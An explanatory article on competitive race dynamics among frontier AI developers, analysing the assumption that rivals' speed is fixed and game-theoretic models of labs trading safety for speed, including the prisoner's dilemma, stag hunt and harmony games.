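# Race dynamics among AI developers and the responsibility of the lab in the lead

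## What an AI race is, and the assumption that rivals' speed is fixed

Several companies are competing to build general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and several Chinese developers. People in the field call these companies labs and commonly describe their competition as a race. In 2026 the labs' leaders and researchers increasingly described it as a dilemma. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* summed up their options as slowing down and perhaps falling behind, or pressing on and perhaps losing control.

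In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, because the company saw this as "the only way to remain at the frontier." He added that he did not mean that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research.

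By the end of the year, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), and Anthropic had delayed a training run by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). But the standard argument that no lab can slow down much alone still rests on the assumption that its rivals would carry on without it.

### Who is ahead

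The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer behind it.

Judging by released models, Anthropic held a narrow lead in late 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). About a week later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place the next day. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

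The order changes with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law. Unreleased systems also make the order harder to judge. Axios reported that in September OpenAI disclosed it had a more powerful model than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just put on sale.

The developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are behind this group. By Epoch AI's index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking skills. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers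 can't easily train toward a test they have never seen, so the longer figure may be the better guide.

### What makes it a race

A race, in the strict sense, needs a prize for arriving first that a close second doesn't share. Most technologies don't offer one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American car policy aims at winning a "car race" against China. The atomic bomb did offer such a prize. America's enemies had the bomb soon afterwards, but the brief interval in which only one side had it was enough to win a war.

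In economists' models of AI races, moving faster raises the risk of catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces such models back to work on patent races in 1979. An ordinary patent race can waste money on duplicated effort, but an AI race could also cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone, whichever firm is responsible.

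People disagree about how much there is to gain from arriving first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and said they had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare reject the idea of a race that must be won at all costs.

Nor does being ahead guarantee the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, gives the frontrunner a chance of winning, if both sides pause, of

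$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. With no lead the chance is 50%. A lead as large as σ makes it about 73%, and a lead twice that size about 88%. The more uncertain the technology, the less a given lead is worth, and the more reason a follower has to stay in.

### A few terms from game theory

Labs are strategically interdependent, meaning that the best choice for each depends on what the others do and how they will respond. A lab's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per actor, such that no actor would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. For example, two labs may both race, each correctly judging that it would lose by being the only one to stop, even though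 both would prefer that neither raced.

The leader's and follower's speeds are strategic complements if the follower's best response to a slower leader is to slow down too, and strategic substitutes if its best response is to speed up. A graph of the follower's best speed against the leader's speed slopes up for complements and down for substitutes.

In the model behind UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms' choices of speed are complements, so a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should expect its competitors to slow as well, and all of them can end up better off. The reverse could also happen if a follower that had little hope of catching up sees the leader slow down, decides it now has a chance to win, and speeds up.

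### The fixed-rival assumption

A flat line on the same graph represents the fixed-rival assumption, the belief that rivals will move at the same speed whatever one does. Axios quoted a pure example from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who explained in September 2026 why America could not pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Experts cited by Fortune (2026) made a weaker claim, that a company slowing by itself would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This claim is weaker because a lab can lose ground even to a rival that slows down, if the rival slows less than the lab does.

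Suppose three labs each assume that the other two will build dangerous systems in about a year, whatever it does itself. Each concludes that slowing down would sacrifice revenue, staff and influence while barely delaying those systems. So all three go at full speed, and each takes the others' speed as confirmation of its assumption. Because none of them slows down, none learns how the others would have responded. The assumption could be false about all three labs and still fit everything they observe.

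More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a statement that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down unilaterally, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The assumption that rivals' speed is fixed can also serve as a moral defence. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, which holds that an act is excusable because someone else would have done it anyway.

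Game theory does not require the assumption that rivals' speed is fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each actor takes the others' strategies as given, but a strategy is a whole plan that specifies what the actor will do in every situation it might face. A follower's strategy could be to train its next model on schedule unless the leader visibly postpones its own, and in that case to wait three months. A leader that takes this strategy as given should expect the follower to wait if the leader postpones, because the strategy already includes that response.

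The error is to treat a rival's actions as fixed when they may depend on what the leader does. If a rival trained new models on schedule all year while the leader was racing, the leader can't conclude that the rival would have kept to that schedule had the leader slowed down.

Some rivals may have the strategy "race regardless," and the fixed-rival assumption is correct about them. The theory allows for such rivals, but claiming that a particular rival is one requires evidence about that rival. There is some evidence that people in races react to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the best behavioural predictor of a player's unsafe move was the opponent's previous move.

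The assumption that rivals' speed is fixed also holds, for a while, for any rival that cannot see what the leader is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a firm's internal capabilities as observable only after a lag, so the follower cannot respond to them until the lag has passed. A lab that slows in secret should therefore expect its rivals to carry on as before. If it wants them to respond, they have to be able to see that it has slowed and believe it.

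Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has treated rivals as both fixed and responsive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or would simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers," which assumes those powers will build it regardless. In the same passage he described Anthropic's aim of a race to the top, in which a careful and successful lab induces its rivals to adopt its safety practices. That only works if rivals respond to what the lab does. The two positions are compatible if American developers respond and Chinese ones do not, but this would need to be shown. A lab that expects rivals to copy its caution should also ask whether they copy its speed.

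### How a leader's speed reaches its rivals

The most obvious way a leader can affect its rivals' speed is by making them fear losing the prize. When the leader jumps ahead, a follower has to revise its estimate of how much time it has left. Pachocki's remark about remaining at the frontier reflects the reasoning of a follower or a narrow leader, and it makes one lab's research agenda depend on where the others are. Public arguments can also raise this fear. A lab that explains why its country must not come second is also telling readers in the other country how much it thinks they would lose by coming second.

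Investors and customers also put pressure on labs to keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story of AI progress, so a lab that seems to be stalling has to consider investors as well as its own pride. Customers can compare products within days of a release. When Gemini 4 Neon appeared, Artificial Analysis reported that it roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks at $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Claude.

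A leader also shows its rivals what is possible. Pachocki recalls that an internal project in mid-2023 first made OpenAI confident that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, its rivals learned that the approach worked without having to take the risk of developing it first. Other labs added reasoning to their own models, and capabilities on Epoch's index have risen faster, a change that Bogaart and colleagues date to late 2024.

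Followers can then copy the method by hiring people who know it or by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI hid o1-preview's written reasoning from users partly to prevent distillation, though Pachocki calls this a secondary reason. Copying matters most to developers who could not afford to discover everything themselves. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether distillation and talent can make up for such a gap.

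When a leader slows down, these channels may not all affect followers in the same way. With fewer demonstrations and less to copy, followers should slow down too, whether or not any of them decides to be careful. Fear could work either way, because a slower leader is less frightening, which might slow followers, but also easier to beat, which might speed them up. A pause by the leader might also make investors more cautious about the whole industry, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a general decline in funding among the ways AI progress could slow. Or investors and customers might move to a follower, which could then afford to go faster.

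### What one lab's delay buys

How long a leader can delay a dangerous capability by slowing down depends on whether its rivals' speed is fixed. In an invented example, a leader is on course to reach a dangerous level of capability at month 12, and its only follower at month 16. The leader slows down without any agreement that binds the follower, and now arrives at month 24. The frontier reaches the dangerous level when the first of the two does, which is month 16 if the follower's speed is fixed.

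| What the follower does | Follower arrives | Frontier arrives | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not react | month 16 | month 16 | 4 months |
| Slows down | month 20 | month 20 | 8 months |
| Speeds up | month 14 | month 14 | 2 months |

The leader gives up the same twelve months in every row, and loses first place in every row. In general, if the follower's arrival moves by *r* months (positive for later, negative for earlier), the delay gained is

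$$\min(24,\ 16 + r) - 12 = \min(12,\ 4 + r).$$

If the follower slows by eight months or more, the frontier is delayed by the full length of the leader's slowdown. If the follower speeds up by exactly four months, the frontier isn't delayed at all. If it speeds up by more than four, the frontier arrives earlier than if the leader had never slowed.

Even if rivals' speed is fixed, then, the leader can delay the frontier by up to the length of its lead. If it had slowed only enough to finish in month 15, it would have delayed the frontier by three months and still come first, provided the follower did not speed up. Under this assumption, slowing by more than the lead causes no further delay, but the leader still has no reason to go as fast as it can.

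If a third developer is due to finish at month 18 whatever the others do, the follower's decision to wait until month 20 gains only six months, because the third developer now finishes first. The least responsive rival limits how much time can be gained, which is why so much of the American argument is about China.

The value of the months also depends on how people use them. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now. He proposes pacing, which means continuing development but advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up.

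The four-month gap in the example is close to Epoch's estimate of how far the best open-weight models lagged in early 2026. The leading American labs are probably much closer together. If the follower were due at month 13 and didn't change its speed, the leader's twelve-month delay would gain only one month. Any further gain would require the follower to slow down too.

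## One-shot models of firms that trade safety for speed

In the simplest models of an AI race, all developers choose once, at the same time, how much safety to give up for speed. One of them wins, and its technology either works or causes a disaster. Economists call such games one-shot or static, and solve them by finding their Nash equilibria. The results are theorems about imaginary firms, so they can show which assumptions produce a dangerous race but not whether real labs meet those assumptions.

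### A race won by cutting safety

Later work on AI races often starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

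A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A team could have high enmity without hating its rival, for example because it expects the rival to misuse the technology. In these terms, someone who argues that America must not come second to China is claiming that *e* is large.

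Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up, its closest follower, by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up. So the runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

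$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore settles at a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or at total safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it on safety. Being less careful would add risk without any benefit, since the leader is already winning.

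With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would have cut its safety enough to win, because winning would have paid almost 0.3, against 0.25 for staying behind.

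| Leader's lead | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are high because the scale runs from total safety to certain disaster, so only the comparisons between them mean much. Still, the formula implies that how careful a leader with a narrow lead can be depends almost entirely on how tempted the runner-up is to trade safety for speed. The top American labs were in roughly this position in late 2026. The leader can't easily widen its lead without going faster, but it may be able to lower the enmity between competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

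### More teams and more information

Enmity also matters when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. That is less strange than it sounds, since a lab may know its resources well and still have no idea how hard the problem is. Suppose there are *n* teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra ε of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

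$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each extra team makes it less likely that any given team will be the one whose carelessness matters, while the advantage of cutting a corner stays the same. When capabilities are public, extra teams do harm in another way: with more teams in the same range, the best two tend to be closer together, and the leader has less room.

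More surprisingly, risk can rise as teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk if teams know no one's capability, including their own, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if everything is public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also take risks if the runner-up is close.

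Both results have exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though total ignorance is still safest. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk when µ is large, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With µ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

In this model, the dangerous information is about capability, because it shows a team how close its rivals are. No team sees how careful another has chosen to be, so it does not follow from the model that labs should hide their restraint. But a lab that makes its slowdown visible may reveal how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

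### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, luck determines a team's capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead makes progress depend on how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

A toy version with two firms, much simpler than theirs, shows how the trade-off works. Each firm has one unit of resources, and puts a share *s* (or *t*, for its rival) into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, *s*/(*s* + *t*). If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the share it put into speed. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs each firm 1, and losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 0. The first firm's expected payoff is then

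$$U(s,t) = \frac{s(1-s) - s^2 - t^2}{s+t}.$$

In equilibrium, both firms put 20% of their resources into speed, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. With five such firms, each puts about 29% into speed and the risk rises to 29%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find an effect in the same direction when more firms divide a fixed total of industry resources, which they call fragmentation. Fragmentation shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports that Dziuda contrasts this with ordinary markets, where more competition is often good for consumers.

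A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, having any rival creates the danger, but the danger is greatest with two competitors, and further ones make everybody more careful. The firms choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest that follows, but past some unknown threshold they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. Only the choice of the firm with the loosest restrictions determines whether that happens.

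Suppose winning is worth a tenth of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe, and a technological advantage is moderately decisive. In the safest equilibrium, the formula for Polborn's numerical example gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe with two firms, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If even a small advantage is very likely to win the contest, the figures are about 42%, 32% and 21%. Risk falls as the number of firms grows because a little extra recklessness is less likely to beat every rival, so a firm gains less from it. Its loss from a catastrophe doesn't shrink in the same way, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," as Polborn writes. The result holds only if no firm values winning so highly that it would accept a coin flip between victory and catastrophe.

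Which of the two results applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. If one system from the least careful lab could ruin everyone, a newcomer no more reckless than the existing labs may not add much risk. If safety depends on large research teams and a lot of computing power, splitting the industry into smaller labs looks worse. Neither model covers the case where both conditions hold, which is possible.

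Polborn's model also comes close to a defence of the fixed-rival assumption. The least careful firm determines the risk, so any firm more careful than that could relax its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without raising the risk. So in equilibrium all firms are equally reckless, and the firm that most wants to win determines which levels of restraint can last. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one firm's caution does not reduce the risk if all the others have dropped every restriction. But unless the contest is too decisive, there is also a more careful equilibrium. A firm in the reckless equilibrium can therefore be right that its caution alone would make no difference, even though the risk depends on which equilibrium the firms choose together.

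### When winning has negative value

In these models, a firm might race even though it expects winning to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* identifies a critical number of firms above which the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize for reaching AGI, but firms race anyway. With fewer firms, the winner can expect to gain from reaching AGI.

Suppose the prize for reaching AGI first is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −4 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% whoever wins. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, to the winner, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, a firm that stays out faces the same 25% chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, an expected payoff of −1. If the firm joins the race and wins half the time, its expected payoff is about −0.63, so it joins. Its rival joins for the same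 reason, although both would have been better off, with a payoff of zero, if neither had built anything.

UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda's explanation of why a firm would race: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race. This would explain how an executive could sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible. It doesn't establish that any particular executive is sincere, because one who thought the risk was small would also race.

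*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region" in continuous time, so the result doesn't depend on firms choosing only once. In this region, competition forces firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose value by doing so.

The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, but raises that chance if the number is above it. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when few firms are racing and less likely when many are. To use this result, a regulator would have to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number,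 which depends on quantities nobody has measured well, including how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes.

### Why a rival slows when a firm commits to caution

The most directly relevant finding for a leading lab is that firms' speeds are strategic complements here, so rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, as UChicago Harris reports.

The two-firm toy model shows why. Suppose one firm commits to putting only 10% of its resources into speed, and its rival learns this before choosing. The rival now wins more often at the same speed, so its own carelessness is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Losing is also less dangerous, because the winner would be a careful firm. And because the rival is already ahead, extra speed raises its chance of winning by less. The rival's best share to put into speed therefore falls from 20% to about 15.5%.

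| Shares put into speed | Cautious firm's payoff | Rival's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 10%, rival stays at 20% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 17% |
| 10%, rival slows to 15.5% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 13% |
| Promise broken: 18%, rival at 15.5% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 17% |

A firm that took its rival's speed as fixed would see in the second row that slowing down cuts its payoff from 0.20 to 0.13, and would decide against it. If it allowed for the rival's response, it would look at the third row and see a gain. The rival gains considerably more, which a board might find hard to accept even when its own company also gains.

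The last row shows why the commitment has to be credible. Once the rival has slowed to 15.5%, the cautious firm would do best to go back up to about 18%. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down, and both firms return to 20%. Even a sincere announcement is therefore not enough. The firm has to give up the option of changing its mind, or face a penalty for doing so that is larger than the 0.05 it would gain. The rival also has to be able to see the commitment before making its own choice, and to check that it is real.

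A law with penalties could commit a firm to safety, as could a contract that an outside party can enforce or past safety spending that the firm can't recover. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* lists commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer among the policies that can improve matters in some circumstances. A government project with a mandate to put safety first would be committed from the start, which would give private firms reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita also infers that a company may call for regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, even if it isn't acting out of public spirit.

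*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a voluntary promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, which would reduce what a firm loses by coming second. Because the promise is voluntary, each firm must also want to join whoever else has joined, and trust the others to pay when the profits arrive, even though that is when they would gain the most by breaking the promise.

How much rivals slow down depends heavily on how the danger works. In Polborn's model, if the firms choose in sequence and each choice is visible, the first can pick the careful equilibrium and the others will match it, which keeps them all from ending up at maximum recklessness. But a firm doesn't benefit from going below that level. With two firms and the moderately decisive contest, if one halves its risk level from 6.7% to 3.3%, the formula implies that its rival will lower its own only to about 4.9%.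 Because the catastrophe risk depends on the more reckless firm, the careful one gives up much of its chance of winning for a modest gain in safety, and ends up worse off than before. Its caution still reduces the danger for everybody else. A lab in this position couldn't justify the extra restraint by self-interest, though it might on other grounds.

### When a rival's haste is a reason to wait

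In the models so far, a faster rival gives a firm reason to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a case where a faster rival gives it reason to slow down, because releasing an AI system also shows everyone whether it is safe.

One model has two firms and two periods. Each firm decides whether to deploy in the first period or to wait and run beta tests, which may or may not detect a dangerous flaw. A firm that deploys an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, pays part of the cost, and can then withdraw the system. Because AI companies build on similar methods, the two firms' systems tend to be both safe or both unsafe. A firm that waits can therefore learn from its rival's experience, but it loses customers because the first to deploy keeps more than half of the market.

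Suppose two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. If they are safe, the whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe release costs the firms in the market 5 in total. One firm is about to deploy. If the second firm deploys at the same time, the two split the first period's expected loss and the second period's expected profit, and the second firm expects to earn 0.3. If it waits, it enters only after its rival's system has proved safe. If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, waiting is worth 0.32, so the rival's early deployment leads the second firm to wait. If the first mover keeps 80%, waiting is worth only 0.16, so the second firm deploys immediately too.

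Choi and colleagues find that firms make different kinds of mistakes depending on how risky the technology is. At lower risk they may deploy too early, which the researchers call a race to the bottom. At higher risk they may deploy less than would maximise their joint profit, because each would rather learn from the other's release. When the risk is high enough, no firm deploys early, and competition no longer distorts the timing. There is also a range in which each firm rushes only if the other does. The researchers name this after the fear of missing out, and it is more likely where beta tests reveal more than a rival's release does.

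So the speeds of two firms can be complements in one market and substitutes in another. If a leader postpones a release, a follower with nobody left to learn from might even go first. But the argument is about releasing products, and it assumes that a company can prevent further harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. A lab can't learn from a rival's catastrophe if nobody survives it, and it can't learn much by watching a rival if the dangerous step is training a system in secret.

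### What a single choice leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues say their equilibrium could be the end of a gradual process in which each team cuts safety a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts again. Their model leaves out these steps and solves only for the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that static race models leave out what firms can observe and how they coordinate over time. They class the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a richer version of the same static game.

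When a rival "responds" to a slower leader in a one-shot model, this usually means that the rival would choose differently in a different race. The commitment result adds a single step, in which one firm moves and the other immediately sees the move and responds. In Choi and colleagues' model, the waiting firm watches its rival and learns whether the product was safe, but the rival has no chance to respond to the waiting firm's caution.

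In a one-shot model, a firm that slows down alone stays slow for good, and its rival has no later chance to follow. A real leader would want to know how long its rivals will take to notice a slowdown, and whether it could speed up again if they ignored it. Answering those questions requires models in which firms observe and respond to one another. Estimating the size of the response requires numbers fitted to the industry, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to supply with a simulation.

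## Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma

People who think AI developers can't risk slowing down often describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description gets the payoffs wrong. Its example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would be unstable because each side would be so tempted to break out of it.

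### Three games with the same prize

In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get a payoff of 0. If one builds it, either that side wins and the other loses, or the system escapes control and both suffer a catastrophe. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90. Each cell below gives the leader's expected payoff, then the follower's. If the first system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

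| 5% risk | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Leader races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If the leader's choice doesn't affect the follower's, the leader should race here whatever it expects the follower to do. If racing made the follower certain to race, pausing would be better for the leader only if it gave at least a 68% chance that the follower would pause too. A follower that saw the leader pause would still get 5 by racing and 0 by pausing, so something outside the table, such as a penalty or the prospect of future rounds, would have to keep it from racing.

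If the risk is 20% and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

| 20% risk | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Leader races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now the leader should do whatever it expects the follower to do. Pausing beats racing by 10 if the follower pauses, and racing beats pausing by 8 if the follower races. So the leader should pause if it thinks the chance of the follower racing is below 10/(10 + 8), or about 56%. If it can pause first, in a way that the follower can see and trust, it doesn't need to guess, because the follower then gets 0 by pausing and −10 by racing.

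Both tables assume that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk is 36% if both sides build.

| 20% risk per system | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Leader races** | −10, −26 | −32, −32 |

In this game, which theorists call harmony, the leader should pause even if it is certain that the follower will race. With these payoffs, the leader should stay out of a race even if its own entry would add only about nine percentage points to the risk. The essay's author accepts in a comment that harmony games become more likely if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. The argument "they are racing, so we must" therefore depends on the rarely stated technical premise that one more racer adds little to the danger.

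### How much risk ends the dilemma

In the essay's model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone is worth less than a mutual pause. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, that happens when the probability of catastrophe exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay was answering the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%." By this formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

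Ash mainly argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. But cooperation in a stag hunt doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares the race to the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the physicists had calculated that this was likely, each country would have had its own reason not to test one.

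The payoff for losing doesn't appear in the formula, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does increase the trust a stag hunt requires. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe (−90 instead of −10), the leader in the 20% game should pause only if it put the chance of the follower racing below 20%, rather than below 56%. So Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret still matters, and the essay itself says that verification and assurance are the hard part.

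### Racing without a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, makes the more basic objection that people can race without having incentives that make racing worthwhile. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, however hard they play. The distinction matters because people use "it's a race" to justify imposing large burdens on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that racing serve the racers' interests.

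Grace compares this to a group of cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing another city haul one in is not enough reason to want one.

But a Trojan horse mostly endangers the city that admits it, while an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, including those who refused to build one. Grace's earlier analogy in Time better fits a shared danger. In it, a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might run anyway. Each extra sprinter strains the ice more, so the crowd may be in a harmony game.

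If racing doesn't benefit the labs, they may not need a treaty to stop. Grace observed for AI Impacts in 2022 that almost everyone in the world avoids eating sand, because hardly anyone has a reason to eat it and people know this.

Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), make the fullest published case against racing in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between states and revise its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers show only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are.

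| Payoff to one side | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

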